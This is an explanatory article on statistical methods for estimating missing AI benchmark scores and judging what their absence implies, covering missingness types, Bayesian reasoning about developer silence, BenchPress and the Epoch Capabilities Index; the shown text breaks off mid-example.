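# Estimating missing AI evaluation results and judging what their absence shows

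## Why evaluation results are missing and when a gap is evidence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a model's score on it is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. For example, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics that required proofs Lean, a proof-checking program, would accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281, a score of about 82%.

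A score table has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and each cell either holds a score or is empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles such a table from public sources, and about three-quarters of its cells are empty. The sources are developers' release announcements and technical reports, leaderboards (public rankings of models), and system cards.

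A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. Some developers call it a model card, and Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarizes its cards, covering capabilities, safety evaluations and the safeguards on deployed models. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and a system card or model card can meet that requirement.

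### Why a cell is empty

Most empty cells have ordinary explanations. The most obvious is money, because nobody pays to run every model on every benchmark. Testing nine models on 341 tasks took Arnal and colleagues 3,069 runs and cost $125,606, or roughly $14,000 per model. That benchmark is expensive, but the cost of cheaper ones adds up too. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of testing AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps), puts a single pass over one software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in its comparison.

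Results can also be missing because the benchmark is newer than the model. A benchmark released in November 2026 has no scores for 2024 models unless someone goes back and runs them, and few people do that for a model that has dropped out of use. People mostly test popular models on popular benchmarks, which is why the filled cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table are bunched together.

Outsiders also cannot test models they have no access to. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and the company showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those scores exist but are missing from public results tables.

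The same episode illustrates secrecy as a reason for missing results. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication, and McCandlish gave two reasons: the detail was commercially sensitive, and it might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how far METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. A developer might withhold the details of a test for weapons knowledge on similar grounds. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 lets developers redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

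Some results are missing because runs fail. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, asked eighteen models for 20,160 pieces of everyday writing and received 19,928. They left the cells for the other 232 blank.

Finally, someone may have withheld a result because it was unfavorable. For example, a developer might run ten benchmarks and publish only the eight on which its new model looks good. This is a form of selection, which is any process that filters which results are reported. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats public tables of models and tasks as suspect because researchers choose which datasets to report on.

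### Three kinds of missingness

These causes all leave the same blank cell, but the damage they do to an analysis differs greatly. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing, and statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missingness based on that paper. Some of the names came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin never used the phrase "missing completely at random" in 1976. Y denotes all the scores, seen and unseen, and R denotes the pattern of full and empty cells.

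Results are *missing completely at random* when the gaps are unrelated to any score, seen or unseen, that is, when P(R | Y) = P(R). *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rate limits, which are providers' caps on how many requests a user may send. If a cap cuts off a few answers at random, the tester loses only some precision.

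Results are *missing at random*, a misleading name, when the gaps depend only on scores that have been seen, so P(R | Y) = P(R | seen scores). Suppose a lab cannot afford to run a hard benchmark on every model. It runs the benchmark on most of the models that did well on a cheap test and on fewer of the rest, choosing at random within each group. The average on the hard benchmark will be too high because strong models are overrepresented. But the cheap test's scores are public, so anyone can correct the average by weighting each group's average by that group's share of all the models.

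Results are *missing not at random* when the gaps depend on the unseen results themselves, even after accounting for everything observed. The clearest example is a developer who sees a low score and leaves it out. This can also happen without anyone hiding a result. Qu and colleagues describe a question that triggers a model's safety mechanisms, so the response is missing because of what the question was meant to test.

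It can be hard to tell why real results are missing. The 232 missing outputs in SlopBench all came from three of the eighteen models, which lost 140, 77 and 15. If outputs had gone missing purely by chance, the gaps would have been spread more evenly. If the failures depended only on which model the researchers were calling, comparisons within each model are still valid. But SlopBench penalizes length, so if runs failed because the answers were too long, the worst outputs would be missing and the three models would look better than they are. Only about 1% of outputs are missing, so the cause matters little here.

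The classification matters because it affects whether an analysis can ignore the cause of the gaps. Rubin proved that a Bayesian or likelihood-based analysis can do so and still be valid if results are missing at random and the quantities that govern the gaps are separate from those that govern the scores. This guarantee does not generally hold when results are missing not at random.

Rubin's definition of "missing at random" concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later writers, as Seaman and colleagues document, require the condition to hold for every pattern that might have occurred. A developer who would have deleted any bad score, but happened to get none, meets Rubin's definition but not the later one. The later definition is more useful for judging a developer's habits.

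### Why the seen scores cannot settle the matter

A score table can provide evidence against the assumption that scores are missing completely at random. If models with missing scores differ systematically from other models on the observed scores, chance is a poor explanation for the gaps. It is harder to tell from the table whether scores are missing at random or missing not at random.

In this hypothetical example, 200 models all have a public score on a cheap test, on which half did well and half did badly. On a harder benchmark with a pass mark, 120 of them have a published result and 80 do not. The last two columns show two possible scenarios for those 80.

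| Cheap test | Passed | Failed | Empty | Empty cells if missing at random | Empty cells if developers hid failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did well | 60 | 20 | 20 | 15 passes, 5 failures | 20 failures |
| Did badly | 10 | 30 | 60 | 15 passes, 45 failures | 60 failures |

If the unseen models perform like the seen ones with similar scores on the cheap benchmarks, 100 of the 200 models can pass the hard benchmark. If every gap is a withheld failure, only 70 can. Both explanations produce the same published numbers, so the first four columns can't show which is correct, and collecting more models in the same way wouldn't help.

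This is a general result. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any statistical model in which the gaps depend on unseen results, there is another in which they do not, and the two fit the observed data equally well. The proof starts by splitting the fitted model into three factors:

f(seen, unseen, pattern) = f(seen | pattern) × f(pattern) × f(unseen | seen, pattern)

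The data can be used to estimate the first two factors, which are the distribution of seen scores for each pattern of gaps and how often each pattern occurs. The last factor comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions. The analyst can therefore replace it with f(unseen | seen), which does not depend on the pattern, without changing the fit to the observed data. The replacement does change the predicted score for each empty cell, which is an estimate of the unobserved result computed from the observed ones.

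Later work has only partly solved the problem. Duan (2020), in *Missing at Random or Not*, offers a test that can distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random, but it needs an instrumental variable, roughly one that directly affects either the result or whether it goes missing, but not both. The analyst has to assume that the variable meets this condition. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that data can refute one variant of "missing at random" but can never confirm it, and describes Rubin's own version as untestable. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) finds the same limit for a newer condition, since no test on the observed data can distinguish two explanations that imply the same observed data.

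That leaves two options, and the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends both. One is to run what-if analyses. If all 80 empty cells above are failures, 35% of the models can pass, and if all are passes, 75% can. The true figure lies somewhere in that range, which is wide but doesn't overstate what is known. The other is to find out more about why the cells are empty.

### What silence is worth

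Knowledge about why developers stay quiet is what turns a gap into evidence. The rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. Let "bad" mean that the model's result on some test is bad, or would be if someone ran the test, and let "silent" mean that the developer reports nothing. Then

P(bad | silent) / P(good | silent) = P(bad) / P(good) × P(silent | bad) / P(silent | good)

The left side is the posterior odds of a bad result, meaning the odds after noticing that no result was reported. These equal the prior odds, from before noticing the silence, times the likelihood ratio of silence, which is the probability that nothing is reported if the result is bad divided by the probability that nothing is reported if it is good.

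Suppose 20% of models like this one would do badly, and developers don't report 80% of bad results and 40% of good ones. The likelihood ratio of a missing result is 80/40, or 2, so the odds that the result is bad rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of one in three. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 models, 20 have bad results and 80 have good ones. Developers don't report 16 of the bad results and 32 of the good ones, so 16 of the 48 missing results are bad.

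So the missing result raised the estimate from 20% to 33%. A suspicious reader tends to raise it much more, but even in this case two out of three models with missing results are fine.

If developers instead report nothing 40% of the time whatever the result, the ratio is 1. Results are then missing for 8 of the 20 bad models and 32 of the 80 good ones. Bad models make up 20% of those 40, the same share as among all 100 models, so a missing result is no evidence about whether a model is bad. The same would be true if developers reported nothing 90% of the time or 5% of the time whatever the result, because only the ratio matters.

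The ratio can also drop below 1. If developers mostly keep quiet about results that would help their rivals, silence will be more common after good results than bad ones. For example, if they withhold 20% of bad results and 40% of good ones, silence lowers the probability of a bad result from 20% to about 11%.

In Rubin's terms, a single cell is missing at random if its ratio is 1 once the analyst has accounted for everything observed, and missing not at random if the ratio is anything else. Nobody can therefore calculate the ratio from the score table alone, for the reason Molenberghs and colleagues proved. The analyst has to base it on outside information about what a developer did at earlier releases, what the test costs, what the law requires, or what someone with access says about the gap.

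That last source can be very informative. METR examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had no further redacted information that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. In both cases, a reader who trusts METR has a reason to assign a low probability to a hidden bad result, which an unexplained gap does not provide.

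### Three absences that look alike

People say "there is no evidence that the model does this" in three different situations: nobody ran a test, somebody ran one but did not report the result, or somebody ran one and found nothing.

Outsiders can't tell from an empty cell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and didn't report the result. The probabilities of silence above combine these two cases, but the chance that a model is bad can differ greatly between them. For example, the 80% and 40% in the worked example could arise if developers skipped the test for 40% of models, regardless of how those models would have done, and tested the rest, reporting every good result but withholding two-thirds of the bad ones. Of 100 models, 40 would then be untested, of which 8 (20%) would be bad, and another 8 would have withheld results, all of them bad.

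If a reader knows only that the developer has reported nothing, the probability of a bad result is one in three, as before. If the reader learns that the developer never ran the test, the probability returns to 20%. If the reader learns that the developer ran it and still reported nothing, the result was certainly bad, because under these assumptions developers always report good results. In practice, developers also withhold good results, for secrecy or for lack of time to write them up. Some also skip a test because they expect to do badly on it, so even an unrun test is weak evidence that the model would do badly. Still, whether anyone ran the test is often the most useful single fact to find out.

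A test that found nothing belongs in the table as a result. When a model in AutoformBench used up its $200 budget on a task without producing a valid proof, Arnal and colleagues recorded a failure. All nine models failed on 59 of the tasks, and those zeros are evidence of how hard the tasks are. The 232 outputs that never reached the SlopBench researchers, by contrast, are missing data. A safety test in which a model never misbehaved is also a result, but how reassuring it is depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. A hundred trials will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand.

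## BenchPress and the score table that is three-quarters empty

BenchPress predicts the empty cells of a score table from the filled ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research released it in June 2026. Developers run dozens of benchmarks on a model at release and run them many more times during development, and the two researchers wanted to know how many of those runs prediction could replace.

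### How they built the table

The researchers began with a few recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and read each one's release post, system card, technical report and page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. These documents usually compare the new model with a few rivals, so the researchers looked up those rivals too, and continued until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had collected 188 models and 316 benchmarks but only 4,493 scores, which covered 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

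Zeng and Papailiopoulos then merged near-duplicates, such as one model at two effort settings, because a predictor could copy scores from one to the other. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the 11,172 cells. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but they don't make the method look much more accurate. Without them, the typical error rises from 4.6 points to 4.9, and with some stricter ones it falls below 4.

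The scores come from tests run in very different ways. The released dataset, *benchpress score matrix*, lists a source and preferred settings for each benchmark. Its column for GAIA, a test of AI assistants, covers only 103 of that benchmark's 466 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades MCPAtlas, a test of tool use. When sources gave different scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked the release post first and leaderboards last. The dataset therefore lists GPT-5.2 at 100 on AIME 2025, a contest of 30 math problems, as in OpenAI's announcement, although a model card gives 99.

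About four in five scores come from developers' materials, but the paper also attributes roughly half to sources other than the model's own developer. Both can be true if many scores come from tables in which developers compare their own models with rivals'. This matters for judging selective reporting, because a developer has no reason to hide a rival's bad results and may have some reason to leave out the good ones.

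### Two latent factors

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity, such as general capability, that accounts for a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. If two factors explain a table, each model needs only two numbers and each benchmark only two weights. A score is roughly the model's first number times the benchmark's first weight, plus the second number times the second weight. Such a table has rank 2. Describing 84 models and 133 benchmarks this way takes 434 numbers, so 2,604 known scores could be enough to work out all 11,172.

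Researchers had found such patterns before. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's survey of earlier work, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac showed in 2024 that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In the same year Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the pattern to make forecasts, a method they called observational scaling laws. They calculated a few capability values for each model from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fitted a separate formula to predict each further ability from those values. This works when nearly every model has scores on the standard benchmarks, and their tables lacked under 5% of the scores. BenchPress has to work from whichever scores are known, because any score in its table might be missing.

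Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how many factors their own table supports by hiding some of the known scores, filling the table using one factor, two factors and so on, and comparing the filled-in values with the hidden scores. Two factors gave the lowest error. The researchers filled the table with Soft-Impute, a standard algorithm that starts with a guess in every empty cell. It then finds the closest approximation to the whole table that has the chosen number of factors, replaces the guesses with the approximation's values, and repeats until the values settle.

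The algorithm might be copying from a close relative of the hidden model, such as the previous version. To test for this, the researchers removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted the rest of each one's scores from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors still did best on the transformed scores that BenchPress uses. On raw scores, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

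This is decent evidence that two is the right number of factors to use, but it doesn't show that models differ in only two ways. The sweep shows how many factors the available scores can support, and with so few cells filled, a third factor could be real but too poorly measured to improve the predictions.

The other evidence comes from smaller, gap-free tables inside the big one. In these, one can directly measure how much of the variation among models each factor explains.

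| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are less decisive than they look. Scores can vary around their average in at most five independent ways with six models, and in at most four with four benchmarks, so two factors were bound to explain much of the variation. Complete sub-tables also consist of popular models on popular benchmarks, where scores may agree unusually closely.

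The larger factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on it, while Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores lowest. The smaller factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents toward one end and web search and competition math toward the other. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, also finds that scores on different benchmarks are correlated. The median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79), which is why Epoch publishes a capability index with a single factor.

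### From known scores to a predicted score

BenchPress first converts percentage scores with the logit transform:

logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform turns a score of 50 into 0, 80 into 1.39, 90 into 2.20 and 99 into 4.60. It stretches the two ends of the scale, where a small change in points can reflect a large change in ability. A model that improves from 98 to 99 halves its errors, whereas the same one-point gain from 50 cuts them by only 2%.

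A toy case shows the difference this makes. Models A and B have taken two benchmarks, and model C has taken only the first.

| Model | Score on first | Score on second | Gap in points | Logit on first | Logit on second | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| B | 60 | 35 | 25 | 0.41 | −0.62 | 1.02 |
| C | 90 | ? | ? | 2.20 | ? | ? |

The second benchmark is harder by 22.5 points on average, and subtracting that from C's 90 gives a predicted score of 67.5. In logits it is harder by 1.00 on average, which puts C at about 1.19, or a score of about 77. The logit gap is almost the same for A and B, whereas the gap in points differs, so there is some reason to prefer 77. On the real table, using the logit reduces the error modestly. With the same fitting method, the median percentage error is 7.8% with the logit and 8.3% without it.

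The toy case predicts a score by adding two offsets, one for the model's general level and one for the benchmark's general difficulty. BenchPress does the same, but it first standardizes the scores because some benchmarks spread models far apart and others bunch them together. It subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation. The resulting value x for model m on benchmark b is the model's distance from the benchmark's average, in standard deviations. BenchPress also standardizes the few benchmarks that don't use percentages, such as ratings in programming contests, but doesn't apply the logit to them.

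The prediction in these units is

x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + uₘ · v_b

Here x̄ is the average of all known values, x̄ₘ is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's. Standardization has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄_b are both zero and only x̄ₘ remains. BenchPress adds the benchmark's difficulty back at the end, when it reverses the standardization.

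The last term is the rank-2 correction. It handles whatever the offsets miss, such as a model that is better at coding than its general level would suggest. Each model has a pair of numbers uₘ and each benchmark a pair v_b, and BenchPress chooses them to minimize

Σ [x(m,b) − offsets(m,b) − uₘ · v_b]² + λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

The sum covers only the known cells. U contains the pairs for all the models and V those for the benchmarks. The term after λ is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in U and V. This penalty stops a model with few known scores from getting extreme values. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set λ to 0.1.

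Finding U and V at the same time is awkward, but each is easy to find if the other is fixed. Given the benchmark pairs, each model's pair comes from a small regression with an exact solution. BenchPress therefore uses alternating least squares, which solves for the models' pairs, then the benchmarks' pairs, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Different random starting points can lead to slightly different answers, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

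Suppose model C gets the pair (0.5, −0.2) and the second benchmark gets (0.8, 0.3). The correction is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34 standard deviations. If the benchmark's standard deviation is 1.1 logits, this adds 0.37 logits to the earlier prediction of 1.19. BenchPress then converts the prediction z from logits back to an ordinary score with s = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). C's predicted score rises from 77 to about 83.

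Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked this recipe after comparing 84 combinations of transforms and methods. Some regression methods were about as accurate but left at least a sixth of the hidden cells blank, because too few models had scores on both benchmarks involved.

### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of a model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this with different random splits. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. Observational scaling laws need a complete set of standard benchmarks, so they first filled in the eight best-covered columns, and the resulting predictions were off by 5.9 points. BenchPress was about as accurate on their larger August 2026 table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with an error of 4.4 points. It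 also beat simple averages on two tables they built from other collections of scores.

Half of the errors are larger than the median, and they could be much larger without changing it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, and these are about 27 points wide. A predicted score of 70 therefore means the true score is probably between about 56 and 84. That is precise enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but most comparisons between leading models involve much smaller differences.

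Putting pairs of models in order is easier. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. Including closer pairs lowered this to 83.8%. BenchPress was worse at finding the best models on a benchmark, identifying about 72% of the true top tenth.

Given a model's scores on only five benchmarks, BenchPress predicted the model's other known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With a set limited to cheap benchmarks, the median error was 4.55 points.

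The median error of 3.93 counts the five visible scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers it a little. A bigger problem is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five by trying candidates on the same table and keeping whichever gave the lowest error, so some of the success is probably luck that wouldn't carry over to new models. They say that the result measures how well the current table can be reconstructed, and that anyone with a different table should choose again.

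Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, gives a reason to take this seriously. Smola used an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, chose benchmarks using nine-tenths of the models, and tested the choice on the rest. None of the selection methods was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. One method was the equivalent of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's rule for Smola's simpler linear predictor. Based on the correlations in the data used for selection, five benchmarks chosen this way should have explained 76% of the variation in the other scores, but on the held-out models the predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

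*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network trained to fill gaps in many kinds of data on the same table. After 15 benchmarks, the network's typical error on new models was 0.91 standard deviations, about a quarter lower than the linear predictor's 1.18. The linear predictor's error was close to that from guessing each benchmark's average.

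These results look much worse than BenchPress's partly because the table was smaller and a third full, so choosing five benchmarks often revealed only one or two scores for a given model. Both papers also used squared errors, which a few bad misses can dominate, while BenchPress used a median, which ignores them. The results are compatible if most predictions are close and some are far off. I would trust the claim about which five benchmarks to run less than the claim that a few known scores help a great deal.

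Zeng and Papailiopoulos's strictest test simulates a new model release. They took 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November, and predicted each model's scores using only the scores of earlier models and a few of its own, picked at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

Known scores again count as zero errors, which distorts the results more here. Grok 3 Beta has 21 published scores. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 errors on predicted scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 published scores, so ten zeros make little difference to its reported median of 5.7 points. The typical model in this test has 34 published scores. With five known, its reported error is at about the 43rd percentile of the errors on predicted scores, which is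 close to their real median. With ten known, it is at about the 31st percentile, so the reported 2.57 is much too low.

All 27 models also had more than 20 published scores, and most were similar in ability to a model already in the table. Predictions tend to get markedly worse for models stronger than any used in the fitting. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found this for a related task.

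### Which predictions to trust

Prediction errors are about forty times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest, so it helps to know in advance which predictions are likely to be good. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested what accuracy depends on by removing parts of the table. Predictions got worse when they removed a model's other scores, a benchmark's other scores, or the models and benchmarks that most resembled the target. Removing every other benchmark on the same subject, or every other model from the same developer, made no clear difference. Similar patterns of scores therefore matter more than a shared subject or developer. Weak models were also harder to predict than strong ones.

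They then trained a small neural network to estimate how far off each prediction would be. Its inputs are measures of this kind of support and of how much BenchPress and about a dozen alternative methods disagree about the cell. The median error was 1.83 points on the fifth of hidden scores whose predictions the network rated most reliable, and 3.10 on the top three-fifths. This may be the most useful part of the work in practice, because someone with a limited budget can accept the reliable predictions and spend the money on running the evaluations whose predictions are doubtful.

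### Adding what a language model knows

BenchPress uses only numbers, so it has no information that Claude Opus 4.7 is a successor to Claude Opus 4.6, or that two benchmarks both test math. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared it with GPT-5.5, which they asked to predict the same hidden scores from the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models. When GPT-5.5 saw the real names of models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.50 points, clearly lower than BenchPress's 4.63. When it saw labels such as "Benchmark A" instead, its error rose to 4.70.

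So the whole advantage came from the names. Some of it could be legitimate background knowledge, such as that a model is good at coding. But the hidden scores are all public, and many may have been in GPT-5.5's training data, in which case it recalled them rather than predicting them. Only background knowledge would help with an unpublished score, and this experiment can't separate its effect from that of recall.

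Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, published in February, tried to get the background knowledge without the memorized answers. Their table has 285 models and 28 benchmarks, mostly tests of understanding images, and is about three-quarters full. STAR begins with a factor model much like the one in BenchPress. It also searches the web for descriptions of each model and benchmark, and a text encoder turns these into numbers that shift the factors. A language model, GPT-5.1, then compares the result with the scores of the model's relatives and of models with similar results. It proposes an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the final prediction is

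predicted score = statistical estimate + confidence × adjustment

In one example, the statistical estimate for the model InternVL3-78B was 95.65. An earlier model in the same family had scored 88.4, and other models of similar size had scored between 86.8 and 88.2, so GPT-5.1 lowered the estimate to 88.65, which was within 0.15 points of the actual score.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues used models from before January 2025 to predict 91 newer ones, hiding 95% of the newer models' scores. That left an average of 1.4 known scores per model. The mean error was 16.55 points for a language model working alone, 8.18 for plain factorization, 6.47 for factorization with the text descriptions, and 5.69 for the full system. Most of the improvement over plain factorization therefore came from the descriptions, before GPT-5.1 made any adjustment. (These are means on a different table, so they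 can't be compared with BenchPress's medians.)

STAR helped most when an entire subject was missing. When all math scores were hidden, factorization had almost no information for predicting them, and its combined error measure was 42 points, compared with 13 for STAR.

To guard against leaks, Wang and colleagues limited searches to the eight days after a model's release and removed benchmark scores from what they found. They also give GPT-5.1's knowledge cut-off as September 2024, before the newer models came out. If this kept leaks out, STAR is better evidence that background knowledge helps than the GPT-5.5 experiment is. But STAR also depends on developers in another way, because Hugging Face pages were its most valuable source of descriptions and developers write many of those pages.

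### What the tests cannot measure

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge several limits. The scores come from different settings, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points, so BenchPress predicts the score someone would likely publish, which may differ from what a careful test would find. The two-factor pattern describes the models of May 2026 and may not hold for later models. They did not test specialized areas such as robotics and speech.

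They also think a predictable benchmark can still be useful. Unlike predicting its score, running it can show where a model fails, whether the model may have seen the test questions during training, and how it handles new kinds of data. For example, a model that has memorized a benchmark's answers will score suspiciously high compared with its other scores, and a tester can notice this only by comparing the real result with the prediction. Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve.

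The most serious limit is that the method was tested only on published scores, which the researchers hid, predicted and then checked. The method is meant to fill cells that have no published score, and the 4.6-point error applies to those only if they resemble the published ones.

Suppose BenchPress predicts 70 for each of 100 models on some benchmark. Eighty of them would score between 65 and 75, and the other 20 would score about 50. If developers publish only the 80, a held-out test, which hides published scores and predicts them, will find no error above five points. It will miss the errors of about 20 points on the withheld scores. The 90% ranges have the same weakness because their width comes from errors on published scores.

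Withholding results can also distort the predictions. A model's predicted scores depend mainly on its average on the benchmarks where it has a result. If its developer reports only the benchmarks on which the model did unusually well, that average is too high, and so are the predictions for the unreported benchmarks.

Some evidence from outside AI shows how much this could matter. Saha and colleagues tested nine methods on 42 general-purpose datasets, deleting values in different ways. The error of Soft-Impute, the algorithm from the rank sweep, was 1.007 in standardized units when the gaps were random and 3.372 when the chance of a gap depended on the hidden value. Part of the increase comes from the units, because the error is relative to the spread of the deleted values, and that spread shrinks when most of them are at one end of the scale. But the error also rose from 0.861 to 1.950 for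 their own network, whose training data included gaps of this kind.

Nobody knows how closely the BenchPress table resembles either case. The usual mathematical guarantees assume that gaps are evenly scattered, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their table are not. Smola says scores in such tables are unlikely to be missing at random, because a model's age, developer and popularity all affect which benchmarks it is run on. These causes are fairly harmless if they have little connection to the missing score once the model's other results are taken into account. If nobody ran a benchmark because it was too expensive, 4.6 points is a reasonable guide to the error, provided the model resembles others in the table. There is no error estimate for results that a developer obtained but left out of its announcement, and statistical corrections for selective reporting need some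 account of how the results were selected.

Someone could check the predictions directly by choosing empty cells at random, running those benchmarks and comparing the results. At least 35 of the 84 models have publicly available weights, so outsiders could do this for a large part of the table without any developer's permission.

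## The Epoch Capabilities Index and models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces each model's row in a score table to a single number, so that people can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. It leaves the table's empty cells blank, unlike BenchPress, which fills them in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an index built on nearly 40 benchmarks. By autumn 2026, it drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to *Included benchmarks*.

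The scale has no maximum. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

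### One curve for each benchmark

The index borrows its formula from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula is

performance = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, reversing the logit transform in BenchPress. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

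Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 145 should therefore score σ(0.21 × −0.4) = σ(−0.084), or 48%, and one with a capability of 150 should score σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08.

| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
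|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is more useful over a wide range.

The formula also works backward. With the score s written as a percentage,

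capability = difficulty + logit(s) / slope

so a 72% on ARC-AGI points to 145.4 + 0.94 / 0.21, which is about 150.

Epoch adjusts some scores before using them. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, so 70% on a test with four options per question becomes 60%. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its three easier tiers, so Epoch treats 57% as a perfect score there.

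Educational testers usually apply item response theory to single questions. Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks because many sources publish only a total score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out the awkward result that the same questions would count twice if someone split a benchmark into halves and entered them separately.

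### How shared benchmarks link the rest

The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. If one group of models had taken only old benchmarks and another group only new ones, adding 50 points to the capability of every model in the second group and to the difficulty of every new benchmark would not change any expected score, so the scores could not be used to compare the two groups.

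A model that took tests from both groups removes this freedom. In this made-up example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Empty |
| R | 88% | 12% |
| Q | Empty | 27% |

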